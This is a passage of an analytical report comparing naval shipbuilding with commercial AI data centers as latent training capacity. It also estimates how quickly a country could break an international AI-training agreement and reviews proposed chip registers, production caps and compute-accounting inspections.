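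These objections rule out using the 232-to-1 ratio to forecast warship output. They are weaker against the view that China's yards give it a naval advantage, because China also makes the specialized parts. CSSC has its own research institutes and claims to develop and produce all of the Chinese navy's main combat equipment. According to CSIS's *Unpacking China's Naval Buildup*, the Office of Naval Intelligence judged in 2020 that Chinese warships were increasingly comparable in quality to American ones.

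Much of the work in a long war also needs no advanced weapons. Merchant yards could repair damaged ships, and merchant ships could carry troops, vehicles and fuel. China prepared for this in 2015 by requiring its new merchant ships to meet military specifications. These cover much more than the deck stiffening that the 1922 treaty allowed. Britain relied on dozens of requisitioned merchant ships in the Falklands War of 1982. One of them, the container ship *Atlantic Conveyor*, carried aircraft to the South Atlantic but had almost no missile defenses, and Argentine forces sank it with two missiles.

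### South Korea and Japan

South Korea builds about half as much merchant shipping as China, and Japan about a quarter, but their navies are a good deal smaller than those fractions of China's. Neither country has a nuclear-powered submarine in service.

Government priorities explain this better than a lack of skill does. Japan and South Korea both build modern destroyers and submarines in yards whose owners also build merchant ships, although their largest destroyers use Aegis, an American combat system. But Japan adopted a pacifist constitution after the Second World War and for decades kept military spending near 1% of its economy, while South Korea has prepared mainly for a land war with North Korea. Both have relied on the US Navy for much of their protection at sea.

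Merchant capacity is therefore poor evidence of what a government intends. Japan plans to double its shipbuilding capacity to 18 million gross tons by 2035, according to Marina Civil's *China maintains shipbuilding dominance as rivals pursue strategic shifts*, but a foreign observer could infer little from the new docks about the future size of Japan's navy. Four countries make a small sample, though, and the two allies might have built much larger navies without American protection. They could still build them if they came to doubt that protection, and would start from a far stronger position than the United States would if it tried to rebuild its merchant industry.

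A country's shipyards could also build for another country's navy. According to The Maritime Executive's *White House Pushes Congress to Build Warships and Non-Combatants Overseas*, reports from Korea indicate that the Trump administration wants foreign yards to build two warships and two noncombatant ships. But in June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee sought to take away the president's power to approve construction abroad, according to Barrett's *Congress seeks to limit US Navy vessels built in foreign shipyards* (2026).

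### American attempts to rebuild

In April 2025, President Trump ordered a plan to revive American shipbuilding, and the White House published it in February 2026 as *America's Maritime Action Plan*. Funaiole quotes the plan's statement that the country lacks the capacity to expand the industry at the rate required. He advised Congress to invest in specialized ships and components and to work with allied builders rather than try to match China.

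The U.S. government's most direct measure against Chinese yards is a set of port fees on Chinese-built and Chinese-operated ships. The administration adopted the fees in April 2025, suspended them for a year that November as part of a trade deal with China, and has since extended the suspension to 9 January 2027 (Schuler 2026, *U.S. Formalizes Two-Month Extension of China Ship Port Fee Suspension*). CSIS's *Are U.S. Policies Eroding China's Dominance in Shipbuilding?* describes changes in where shipowners placed their orders in 2025, which coincided with the prospect of fees. Any harm to Chinese yards was brief, since they won 74% of orders the following year.

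The main shipbuilding bill in Congress is the SHIPS for America Act, which aims to rebuild shipyards, train workers and make American-flagged ships more competitive. The House included parts of it in its annual defense bill. *More Than 100 Lawmakers Push to Include SHIPS for America Act* (Schuler, 2026) reports that 119 members of both parties asked congressional leaders in late October 2026 to keep those parts and consider the rest, while the two chambers were still negotiating the final text. They noted that fewer than 100 American-flagged ships carry international trade, compared with more than 5,500 Chinese ships. The United States therefore has few merchant ships to requisition in a war.

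Other proposals are smaller or have stalled. The defense bill left out Maritime Prosperity Zones, which would offer incentives for maritime investment (Murray, 2026, *National Defense Bill Lacks Maritime Prosperity Zones*). The Senate has proposed a record $110 million in grants for small shipyards, but Congress was still negotiating the amount in late November (The Waterways Journal, 2026, *Senate Panel Eyes Small Shipyard Funding*). Schuler (2026), in *Democratic Sweep Puts Trump's Maritime Agenda in Question*, thinks the Democrats' victory in both chambers that month added to the uncertainty, although the SHIPS Act has sponsors in both parties.

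The largest new investment comes from South Korea. The Korean group Hanwha bought the Philly Shipyard for $100 million in 2024 and later announced a $5 billion expansion. The yard occupies part of the former Philadelphia Navy Yard, which built battleships during the Second World War. Another Korean builder, HD Hyundai, agreed in 2025 to work with a yard in Tampa on container ships. Funaiole expects Korean and Japanese firms to invest more if the United States can offer them dependable long-term orders.

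## Commercial data centers as capacity for training frontier AI, 2023–2026

Merchant shipyards lacked the turrets that warships needed, but commercial data centers already contain the chips needed for training, which produces or improves an AI model, and for inference, which runs a finished one. Their latent capacity depends on the number of chips and on whether their owners have everything else a training run needs.

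### How many chips there are and who uses them

Analysts usually measure compute, or computing power for AI, in H100-equivalents. One unit is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. To convert another chip, analysts divide its maximum number of 8-bit calculations per second by the H100's. Google's TPUv7, for example, counts as about 2.3 H100-equivalents.

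The research group Epoch AI, in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), estimates that chip designers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, roughly three times as many as a year earlier. Some were not yet installed. About 16 million were operating if installation took three months, and about 12 million if it took six.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives estimates for the five frontier developers with the most compute. SpaceXAI is Elon Musk's AI company, formerly called xAI and now part of SpaceX.

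| Developer | H100-equivalents in use, December 2025 (median) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The medians add up to about 6.1 million, which is 38% of an operating stock of 16 million or 51% of a stock of 12 million. Epoch AI's conclusion that the five probably used less than half therefore depends partly on how quickly data centers installed their chips.

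The ranges are wide because only OpenAI has disclosed its capacity over several years. It reported 0.2 gigawatts of electrical power at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts power into chips, then checks the result against OpenAI's reported cloud spending, which implied a similar 1.64 million. Its estimate for Anthropic relies mainly on a memo in which OpenAI described its rival's capacity to investors. Google and Meta own far more compute than their AI laboratories use, so Epoch AI had to estimate each laboratory's share.

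Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. They rent much of it to other firms and also use it for recommender systems, which choose the advertisements and videos people see. Smaller developers and companies working on video, biology and robotics use some of the rest. Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts 72% of the compute added since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China, including Chinese-made chips.

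Figures for 2026 are less complete, but the stock has kept growing. Quarterly sales of compute have risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom, which supplies Google's chips, shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents, a tenth of what all chip designers combined had sold by the end of 2025. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure that quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, compared with a reported $6.8 billion on cloud compute in all of 2025.

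OpenAI and Anthropic have been growing faster than the industry as a whole, so their share of the stock of compute is probably rising. If this continues, the balance of compute will shift from firms that have never trained a frontier model toward the two that do so regularly.

### Research and customers in the same fleet

In 2025, OpenAI used about half its compute to serve customers and half for research, which includes training. In 2024, it used more for research than for serving customers. Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on compute for research and training in 2025 (about 60%) and $2.7 billion on inference (about 40%), according to Epoch AI.

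If OpenAI had stopped serving customers at the end of 2025, it could have roughly doubled its research compute, from about 0.9 million H100-equivalents to 1.7 million. A government that took over the cloud companies' other chips as well could have added several times as much.

Developers can't redirect all the chips that run their models. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also offer some of these models through their own services, and Epoch AI says the developer may have no control over that compute. Such compute made up roughly 10% of Anthropic's total in 2025. For OpenAI, the compute Microsoft used to serve its models may have been up to a quarter the size of OpenAI's own fleet. Contracts would be a weaker obstacle for a government. In 1917, American officials took over every unfinished steel hull in the country, regardless of who had ordered it.

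Losing the customers would be expensive. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) compares supply and demand in tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. Demand seems to be growing about tenfold a year, while capacity grows 3.4-fold. These estimates are very uncertain, but in a shortage data centers would be like the American merchant yards of 1917, which had too many commercial orders to build destroyers.

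### What training needs besides chips

The main difference between the two uses is how much the chips have to communicate. To train a large model, engineers divide the work among thousands of chips. Each group of chips processes a different batch of text and calculates how the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, should change. The groups then combine these changes, update the weights and begin the next batch. A training run repeats this cycle many thousands of times, and chips are idle while they wait for data.

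For a model with a trillion weights, like the Chinese model Kimi K2.6, one full set of corrections is 2 terabytes if each correction takes up two bytes. Each server in the original Colossus, xAI's training cluster in Memphis, had eight network links of 400 gigabits per second, according to the engineer Glenn Lockwood. Such a server could send the full set in about 5 seconds, while a single 1-gigabit-per-second link would take almost four and a half hours. Real systems divide and compress the data, but the gap remains very large.

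Inference needs far less communication between racks than training does. Epoch AI estimates that a rack of 72 linked Nvidia chips running Kimi K2.6 could write about 400,000 tokens per second while reading eight times as many. At roughly four bytes per token, that is about 15 megabytes per second, which a 1-gigabit link could easily carry. A site built only for inference can therefore have fast links inside each rack and a cheap network between racks. Large sites that cloud companies rent to AI developers usually have fast links throughout. At a site without them, the owner would have to install switches, cables and network cards before a large training run could work well.

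In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) treat these links as one of the more promising ways to tell the two uses apart. They also warn that distributed training, which spreads one run over several sites, could let groups of perhaps 5,000 chips work together on a large model. As these methods improve, an owner has less need for a fast network across one very large site.

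Training also takes more memory than inference. With 4-bit weights, Kimi K2.6 occupies 500 gigabytes during inference. A common training method needs about 16 bytes per weight to store the weight, its correction and a record of past corrections. A trillion weights therefore need about 16 terabytes, more than the 13.4 terabytes of fast memory in a rack of 72 GB200 chips. A large inference site has plenty of memory in total, but a single training run can use it only if the site's network can join the racks.

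The site already has power and cooling for its chips, which each draw around 1,000 watts at full load. But chips in a training run tend to start and stop together, so demand for electricity can swing sharply. The operator may need batteries or special software to smooth it.

Storage is seldom a problem. Twenty trillion tokens of text, at four bytes each, would take up 80 terabytes, which fits on a few large hard drives. The operator also needs room for regular backups of the model, and video takes much more space than text, but cloud companies already store far more data for their customers.

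The data is harder to prepare than to move. Those 80 terabytes would arrive in less than two hours over a 100-gigabit link. A frontier developer already has a collection that its staff have spent years choosing and cleaning, but a cloud company that only rents out chips may have nothing comparable.

Inference software can't train a model, but training software is widely available. Google Cloud's *AI accelerator performance and benchmarking* recommends MaxText for Google's chips and Megatron for Nvidia's. It also warns that a model trained on one kind of chip may not run well on another without changes.

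Very large training runs need software that can recover from hardware failures. If each chip failed once in five years (an invented rate), a run on 100,000 chips would have about 55 failures a day. A failure during inference interrupts the requests on one rack, but a failure during training can stop the whole run until the software replaces the chip and reloads a backup.

Experienced staff are the hardest of these requirements to find at an ordinary cloud site, and even a frontier developer can be short of them. One measure of their work is model FLOPs utilization, the share of the chips' theoretical maximum computing speed that goes into useful calculations for the model. xAI achieved only about 11% with around 500,000 Nvidia chips, according to an internal memo described to The Information. Mujtaba reports 43–46% for Meta and Google in *xAI Is Reportedly Using Just 11% of Its 550,000 NVIDIA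 GPUs*. At 44%, about 125,000 chips would have done as much useful work as xAI's 500,000.

This comparison may be unfair to xAI if the figures for Meta and Google come from single, well-tuned runs. Even so, an observer who estimated xAI's training output from its chip count alone could have arrived at several times the true figure.

### Reinforcement learning

Fast links matter most in pretraining, when a model learns by predicting large amounts of text. Developers then improve the model through reinforcement learning. The model attempts many tasks, such as programming problems, and a grader scores each attempt. Software adjusts the model's weights to make successful attempts more likely, and the model tries again.

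Generating these attempts is inference, and on long tasks it can use most of the compute, since the model may write many thousands of tokens for each score. Each group of chips can work on its own tasks, and only has to send back the finished text and occasionally receive new weights. Sending a new set of weights for Kimi K2.6 would take about 40 seconds over a 100-gigabit link.

Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips and generating attempts takes 80% of the compute (both numbers are invented). Only the 20,000 chips that update the weights would need very fast links to one another. The other 80,000 could be at ordinary inference sites. Pretraining a model on all 100,000 would require fast links among all of them.

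A company can also do this kind of training in a data center it doesn't own. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, trained its Composer model with reinforcement learning on SpaceX's Colossus 2, according to Measured AI's *xAI's Colossus Cluster*.

Reinforcement learning works only if the model can already succeed at some of the tasks. An owner of inference chips would therefore need the weights of a strong model to start from. Frontier developers have these, and anyone can download the weights of models such as Kimi K2.6. Scher and Thiergart focused on pretraining but expected that governments might later have to address inference and later stages of training. As reinforcement learning uses a larger share of compute, a limit on pretraining alone covers less of what makes a model capable.

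### Chips made for inference

Some chips are much better suited to inference than to training. How fast a model writes text usually depends on how fast the chip can fetch weights from memory. Most AI chips keep the weights in separate memory modules next to the processor. *The case for more fine-grained tracking of compute for AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains that Groq and Cerebras instead build memory into the chip itself. It gives the memory bandwidth of Groq's chip as 150 terabytes per second, roughly 15 times that of Nvidia's B200.

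Memory built into the chip is fast but takes up a lot of space, so there is less of it. A large model must therefore be spread over many such chips, and training requires even more of them because it uses more memory. The design can still be used for training, and Cerebras sells its systems for both training and running models. A designer who wanted a chip that could only run models would have to leave out something that training depends on, such as fast connections to other chips.

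Very little of today's stock is limited to inference. The chips covered by Epoch AI's estimates, from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, provide the large majority of the world's AI compute, and nearly all of them can do both training and inference. Amazon says its Trainium chip, despite the name, is for both. Scher and Thiergart list inference-only chips among the technologies that developers would have to start work on early if governments wanted to rely on them.

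Chip designers are improving inference faster than raw calculating power. Epoch AI found in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit computing power had grown 2.6-fold. Better memory and faster links between chips also help training, but usually less, because training depends more on calculating speed. Estimating training capacity from how many tokens the world's chips can produce would therefore exaggerate its growth.

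### How quickly a data center can change its work

On 6 May 2026 Anthropic announced that it would rent all of Colossus 1. Epoch AI has put the site's capacity at about 300,000 H100-equivalents, or 276,000 in its more detailed data center directory. Anthropic expected access to more than 220,000 Nvidia chips within the month, according to Axios' *Anthropic will get compute capacity from SpaceX* (2026). Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown said the company would begin increasing inference there "in the next few days", according to Techopedia. Epoch AI assumes that Anthropic was using the site by 1 June.

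A quarter of a million chips passed from one frontier developer to another in about a month. By comparison, British yards needed one to two months to turn a single liner into an armed merchant cruiser.

But this conversion went from training to inference, the opposite direction from a breakout. xAI had used Colossus 1 to train its Grok models, and Anthropic wanted it to serve paying subscribers. Inference is easier to start because each rack can begin work as soon as it is ready, whereas a large training run would have needed all the racks to work together. The rental is good evidence that an owner can quickly hand over a site and load new software, but weak evidence about how soon a former inference site could train a frontier model.

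Colossus 1 may no longer have been fit for any training. According to Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design*, xAI couldn't use it to train Grok because it contained different types of chips. SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, had earlier called it the largest fully operational single cluster, excluding Google's, and counted roughly 200,000 H100 and H200 chips and 30,000 newer GB200s in it.

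The mixture of chips alone would not have been a serious obstacle. By Epoch AI's conversion, each GB200 counts as about 2.5 H100s, so the whole site is equivalent to about 276,000 H100s. If a training run gave every chip the same amount of work, the GB200s would be idle much of the time, and the site would perform like 230,000 H100s, a loss of about a sixth. xAI could also have left out the GB200s and trained on the other 200,000 chips.

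The chips' age is at least as good an explanation for the rental. Nvidia released the H100 in 2022. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) reports that the last frontier model trained on a leading chip came out a median of 3.9 years after the chip did, which for the H100 would be 2026. Older chips still work, but newer ones do more for the same money and electricity. A government in a hurry might accept the extra expense, as the Admiralty accepted smaller guns when it put old turrets on the *Vanguard*.

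A conversion in the other direction, taking such a site away from customers, would mean giving up a great deal of revenue. Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 1 cost $12.9 billion to build.

New chips take longer to put to work than chips already installed. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, disclosed in May 2025 that it needed about three months to install hardware after delivery. By late 2025 it was doing so "within weeks". Installation is the closest counterpart to fitting out a ship, which took about eight months for a *Tacoma*-class frigate. CoreWeave's figures leave out the much longer time it takes to manufacture the chips and build a data center with enough power.

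### The counterpart of armor and turrets

The table compares what a merchant shipyard could contribute to building a cruiser or battleship with what a commercial data center could contribute to training a frontier model.

| | Merchant shipyard | Commercial data center |
|---|---|---|
| Site | Slips and cranes, often too small for the largest warships | Building, power and cooling, adequate at large sites |
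| Main machinery | Engines too weak for cruisers and destroyers | The same chips that training uses |
| Missing equipment | Armor, heavy guns, turrets and fire control | At some sites, fast links between racks |
| Preparation | Months or years of fitting out by specialists | Hours or days to load software and data; longer to make a large run efficient |
| Workforce | Platers and riveters, but few turret fitters | Server technicians, but few AI researchers unless a developer runs the site |
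| Useful stocks | Guns and turrets from old warships | Saved weights of finished models |

One view is that AI has no bottleneck equivalent to the armor and turrets that limit warship production, because its chips are general-purpose. The chips are the hardest part of an AI system to make. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all of them, three companies make most of their fast memory, and the Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the most advanced machines for printing their circuits. These firms limit how quickly the stock of chips can grow, but a finished data center, unlike a cargo ship, already contains this hardest part.

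Costs support this view. A merchant yard lacked some of the most expensive parts of a warship, whereas a commercial data center already has the most expensive input to training. Chips and computing time account for 54% to 62% of all spending at AI companies that publish enough detail, according to Epoch AI.

The opposing view is that networks, research skill and experiments together form a bottleneck as serious as the turret works. In 2024 most of OpenAI's research compute went to experiments rather than the final training of the models it released. Researchers use these experiments to learn which data, designs and settings work before committing to a large run. A cloud company that started training would have the chips but not these results, so it would have to repeat the experiments, hire people who remembered them or settle for a weaker model.

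Meta's experience shows that even a rich company with its own researchers needs more than chips to compete in frontier AI. At the end of 2025 it owned about 2.3 million H100-equivalents, more than OpenAI was renting, though it used many of them to recommend posts and advertisements. Meta had also offered leading researchers enormous pay that year, and in May 2026 Epoch AI still described it as spending heavily to catch up.

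Each view fits a different kind of country. The first is closer to the truth for a country whose companies already train frontier models. Those companies have the software, data and experimental results, and they rent many of the same data centers as other customers. A country with large inference sites but no experienced developers is more like Britain in 1939, which had many slipways but too few pits for assembling gun turrets. Such a country's chips would be much less useful until it acquired the necessary skills, although it could start from a downloadable model.

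A shortage of skill also limits output differently than a shortage of turrets did. Each new battleship needed its own turrets, but engineers can copy training software to a second site at almost no cost, and one team can direct work at both. A developer that has learned to train well on 100,000 chips will face more failures and network problems when it adds another 100,000, but it will not have to relearn everything.

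AI may also relieve the shortage of researchers. In the autumn of 2026, the value of the work coding agents did for OpenAI's researchers, measured at customer prices, was doubling roughly every month. The agents can't yet replace experienced staff generally. In November, Epoch AI tried six models, including the two that led its index of AI capabilities, on tasks from its daily work, and none met the standard it expects of employees. But the agents run on inference chips, so as they improve, a data center could help with AI research while still doing only inference. A merchant yard couldn't help a turret works in this way by building more cargo ships.

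## Estimates of how fast an AI agreement could be broken, and proposed limits on conversion

No international agreement limits how much compute a developer may use to train an AI model, so researchers use arithmetic and models of proposed agreements to estimate how quickly a country could break such an agreement. Most of their estimates assume that the country already has the software, data and staff to train frontier models.

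### How long a training run takes

The basic estimate is a division:

time = operations needed ÷ (number of chips × operations per second of each chip × utilization).

Epoch AI lists the training run for xAI's Grok 4 as the largest of known size, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. An H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers. At 40% utilization, one million H100s would perform 4 × 10²⁰ useful operations per second and finish the run in about 14.5 days.

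Newer models probably took more operations to train. *AI Loops 101 (Part 3). Beyond AI Training* (Parekh, 2026) cites a New York Times figure of nearly 10²⁷ for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests 1.3 × 10²⁷ for a 2026 model, probably Anthropic's Mythos 5. On the same million chips, these runs would take about 29 and 38 days.

The answer depends heavily on the inputs, as the table shows for one million H100-equivalents.

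| Training run | Time |
|---|---|
| 5 × 10²⁶ operations, 40% utilization | 14.5 days |
| The same, with faster 8-bit calculations | 7 days |
| The same, with 16-bit calculations and the 11% utilization reported for xAI | 53 days |
| 10²⁷ operations, 40% utilization | 29 days |

Crossing a legal limit could take much less time. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes banning any training run above 10²⁴ operations. A million H100s would pass that limit in about 42 minutes. But that run would have used only about a thousandth as many operations as GPT-6 Astra's training. The country would have gained little by breaking the agreement, so other governments would worry instead about the breakout that takes weeks.

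### The research before the final run

*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, and that 9.6% of it went to the final runs of models it released. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic training data and models that OpenAI never released. If a country needed ten times as much chip time for the whole project as for the final run, the 14.5 days would become about 145. For a model the size of GPT-6 Astra, the project would take more than nine months.

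Denain and Wu found the same pattern at two much smaller Chinese developers. Final training runs took 12.3% of research spending at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, or about 12% at MiniMax without its video models. If final runs took 22.6% of spending, the project would take about 64 days instead of 145.

These shares measure spending rather than operations, which makes them more useful for estimating time, because a rented chip costs about the same per hour whether it is busy or idle. The ratio is still a crude guide to a single project. OpenAI's budget covered many products and some research unrelated to any of them, so one model might need less. On the other hand, researchers have to interpret one experiment before they can design the next, and more chips would not speed up their thinking.

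A country could also do much of the research before it broke the agreement. If the agreement banned only large training runs, small experiments would remain legal, and the breakout time could shrink to little more than the length of the final run. In 1909 the Admiralty similarly suspected German yards of gathering material before they had official contracts.

Diverting the chips would hurt a company's business, but less than it once would have. When OpenAI had about 500,000 chips, a researcher at Epoch AI calculated that one very large run would tie up around half of them for three months. He said in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that this "would be pretty irresponsible", because the company needed the chips for customers and experiments. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s in December 2025. Half of those could complete 10²⁷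 operations in about 33 days, and OpenAI was already using roughly half of its compute for research.

### Gan's model of a pause

These calculations treat the number of chips as fixed, but it would probably grow during an agreement. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models how this growth would affect a pause between two countries, a leader and a follower six months behind.

The follower improves its AI through its own research and by learning from the leader's work, which is called diffusion. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, so it contributes less as the gap shrinks. The follower therefore takes 12 months to close a six-month gap if only the leader stops.

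If both countries stop developing stronger models but keep adding chips to serve customers, neither country's AI improves and the gap between them stays the same. But if the follower later starts a secret program, it will have more compute for research and can close the gap sooner.

A simplified version of Gan's model gives the catch-up time as

T = ln(1 + u) ÷ δ,

where δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month, and u is the follower's initial progress from diffusion divided by its progress from its own research. A six-month lead and a 12-month catch-up time imply that u is about 3.9 and δ about 0.13.

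Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, but that quadrupling it only doubles the speed of research. After a year's pause, the follower's own research would be twice as fast, so u would halve and the catch-up time would fall to 8.2 months. After a two-year pause, the catch-up time would be 5.1 months. Gan's full model, in which better AI also speeds up AI research, gives 8.61 and 5.74 months.

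The shrinking time matters because the leader must discover the secret program and restart its own before the follower overtakes it. For example, inspectors who needed ten months to find a violation would find it in time at the start of the pause but too late after a year.

Gan also estimates how much monitoring is enough to deter cheating. In the example, each country gets a payoff of 2.5 from the agreement, 1.0 from an open race and 3.2 from a breakout that its rival fails to answer. A country caught in time gets 1.0, the same as in an open race. A 32% chance of being caught in time is enough to deter cheating, because the expected payoff from cheating is then 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5, which is no better than complying. But a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time.

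The two countries have to pay for more monitoring to keep the same chance of discovery in a shorter period. Each gains 1.5 from the agreement compared with a race, so neither will pay more than that.

| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time | Monitoring cost as a share of each country's gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 months | 57% |
| 6 | 10.25 months | 67% |
| 12 | 8.61 months | 80% |
| 18 | 7.10 months | 97% |
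| 24 | 5.74 months | 120% |

In this example the agreement stops being worth its cost after 18.9 months. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement would last 31.8 months. If the leader needed a month to restart its program after discovering the violation, it would last only 14.8 months. Gan chose the payoffs and monitoring costs for illustration, so these figures are not forecasts of how long a treaty would last.

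### What the result depends on

The most important assumption is that compute keeps growing quickly. When Gan assumes that it doubles every three months instead of six, the agreement lasts 10.9 months instead of 18.9. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, measures slightly slower growth than Gan's main assumption. Using seven months in the simplified formula raises the catch-up time after two years only from 5.1 months to 5.9.

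But those measurements come from a period when developers were racing to train larger models. Developers might buy fewer chips during a pause, although they would still have customers to serve. Gan applies the model to a proposal by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, for a pause from 2035 to 2040. If compute doubled every six months for those five years, it would grow about a thousandfold, and the simplified formula would put the catch-up time at less than a month. Growth seems unlikely to continue at that rate for so long, and the catch-up time would stop falling if compute stopped growing.

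The catch-up time also depends on how much of the follower's progress comes from diffusion. The six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time are judgments by the AI Futures Project. In Gan's model, they imply that diffusion supplies 81% of the follower's initial progress, a share nobody has measured directly. A follower that relied less on diffusion and more on its own compute would catch up faster. With as much compute as the leader, it would need only 4.4 months at the start of the pause.

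China, which has received about a seventh as much new compute as the United States since 2022, is probably somewhere in between. By Gan's rule for converting compute into research speed, a country with a seventh of the leader's compute would do its own research about 37% as fast as the leader. In Gan's two closest cases, at 27% and 42%, the catch-up times at the start are 9.1 and 7.6 months. Twelve months may therefore be too long, though national totals are only a rough guide because several companies share each country's chips.

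The model also counts overtaking the paused leader as a success. In the main example, however, the overtaken leader would restart on schedule, with much faster research of its own, and would still be the first to build AI better than human scientists in every field. A breakout would therefore benefit the follower only if it could use its temporary lead, for instance to gain a military advantage. Gan acknowledges this, and it is probably the most serious objection to treating the 5.74 months as a deadline.

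However, AI chips would still have customers during a long pause in AI training, so the pause would probably not wear down chipmakers the way the naval building halt wore down the makers of armor and heavy turrets. Those makers had few customers besides navies.

### Building a data center for the purpose

A country without large data centers would have to build one first. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) uses Epoch AI's records to estimate how long this might take. The fastest completed frontier data center took about 4 months to build, and the fastest planned one of around a gigawatt would take 12 months. Ordinary projects take longer, and both figures assume the builder can get the chips.

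Finke uses the shorter time to decide how much notice a country should have to give before leaving an agreement. He imagines a country outside the agreement that has bought enough chips for a training run at the legal limit and is starting to build a data center for them. The members would need to be free to resume their own training before it finishes, so he recommends a notice period of 4 months. In a study he cites of 86 international agreements, about 28% had notice periods of 4 months or less. Japan's withdrawal from the naval treaties took about two years.

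A four-month notice period would leave no margin if the members discovered the new site halfway through construction. It would also give them little protection from one another, because a member with data centers already running could collect data and test its software during that period, then begin a large training run the day it ended.

### Registers of chips

Scher and colleagues propose an agreement, led by the United States and China, that would limit AI training and the equipment for it. Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be in a facility declared to an international technical body. Governments would have 120 days to find these clusters and list the location, type and number of their chips and how the chips are linked. They would then update the list every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips.

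Scher and colleagues cite the Washington treaty as a precedent, because its members exchanged lists of their capital ships and told each other when they replaced one. The register they propose would go further, more like a list of every slipway and turret factory.

The registration threshold of 16 chips is based partly on how long a banned training run would take on so few. Using 8-bit calculations at 50% utilization, 16 H100s would take 7.3 days to perform 10²² operations, above which a run would need approval, and two years to perform 10²⁴, above which it would be banned. In 2025 that many chips cost about $500,000, so very few hobbyists would have to register.

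Scher and colleagues think that a site with 100,000 chips would be difficult to hide because of its size and electricity demand, and that intelligence agencies could probably locate one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect that a site with fewer than 100 would be very difficult to find. At the same speed and utilization, 1,000 hidden H100s could reach the legal limit in 12 days, but they would need 32 years to match the size of GPT-6 Astra's training run. To catch up with today's frontier, a secret program starting from nothing would therefore need a site so large that intelligence agencies would have a good chance of finding it.

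Better training methods would change this calculation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. A run of 10²⁷ operations on 10,000 H100s would take a little over three years. After three more years of such progress, the same chips could train an equally capable model in about six weeks. The proposal therefore also restricts research into better training methods, a restriction that Scher and colleagues concede is controversial and normally a bad idea.

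The register would be a moderate burden on commerce. Owners of large data centers could keep their chips in place, but owners of smaller clusters might have to move theirs to a declared site and use them remotely. Every transfer would need approval. The loss of secrecy would be a greater burden, since each government would learn where its rivals' computing power was and how much they had. The register is partly meant to make the chips easier to disable if a country breaks the agreement, so a government that feared an attack would have good reason to object.

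### Limits on making more chips

The same proposal would let its governing council cap the number of AI chips made each year. Factories could replace aging chips and modestly expand the supply, but a country could not build up a large surplus and then withdraw from the agreement. If the cap worked, it would slow the growth in compute that shortens the response window in Gan's model.

A cap would be expensive because customers already want more computing power than data centers can supply. It would also require inspectors to watch the factories that make processors and memory, whose production methods are valuable trade secrets. Scher and colleagues think monitoring is feasible because few companies make the most advanced parts, although China is developing its own suppliers.

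Destroying the existing chips and the factories that make them would delay a breakout much more, perhaps by a decade or longer. Scher and colleagues decided against it because people would lose the use of today's AI. They accepted a shorter breakout time and chose to rely on inspection.

### Inspection and compute accounting

A register would show where the chips were but not what they were doing. Inspectors could visit the sites, install cameras and measure electricity use, heat and network traffic. Under compute accounting, an operator would also declare the jobs its chips had run, and inspectors would check that these jobs accounted for the work the chips could have done. They could rerun some of the jobs to check the declared results. Scher and colleagues draw these methods from the wider verification literature, including 2025 studies by Baker and colleagues and by Harack and colleagues.

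The accounts would have to be very accurate to enforce a limit of 10²⁴ operations. At 40% utilization, 100,000 H100s perform about 10²⁶ operations in a month. If the declared jobs left just 1% of this work unexplained, that would be enough for a banned training run. But a run of 10²⁷ operations would occupy the whole site for almost ten months, so the accounts could reveal an attempt to match the frontier even if they were too rough to catch every violation.

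Rerunning jobs would take chips away from customers, and operators would have to switch off any chips whose use inspectors could not verify. Training runs above 10²² operations could not start without written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors. These burdens might be acceptable to a company that mainly serves finished models but severe for one that often trains new models.

Secrecy is a bigger obstacle. Inspectors would need to see training code and data, which are among a developer's most valuable secrets and may contain customers' personal information. Inspecting military data centers would raise further objections. Scher and colleagues propose supervising the inspectors, logging what they look at and forbidding them to remove data. Sensitive sites could rely more on automated monitoring and admit fewer foreign visitors. Chips that could securely report their own use would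 reduce the need for visits, but Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that these would take two to five years to develop.

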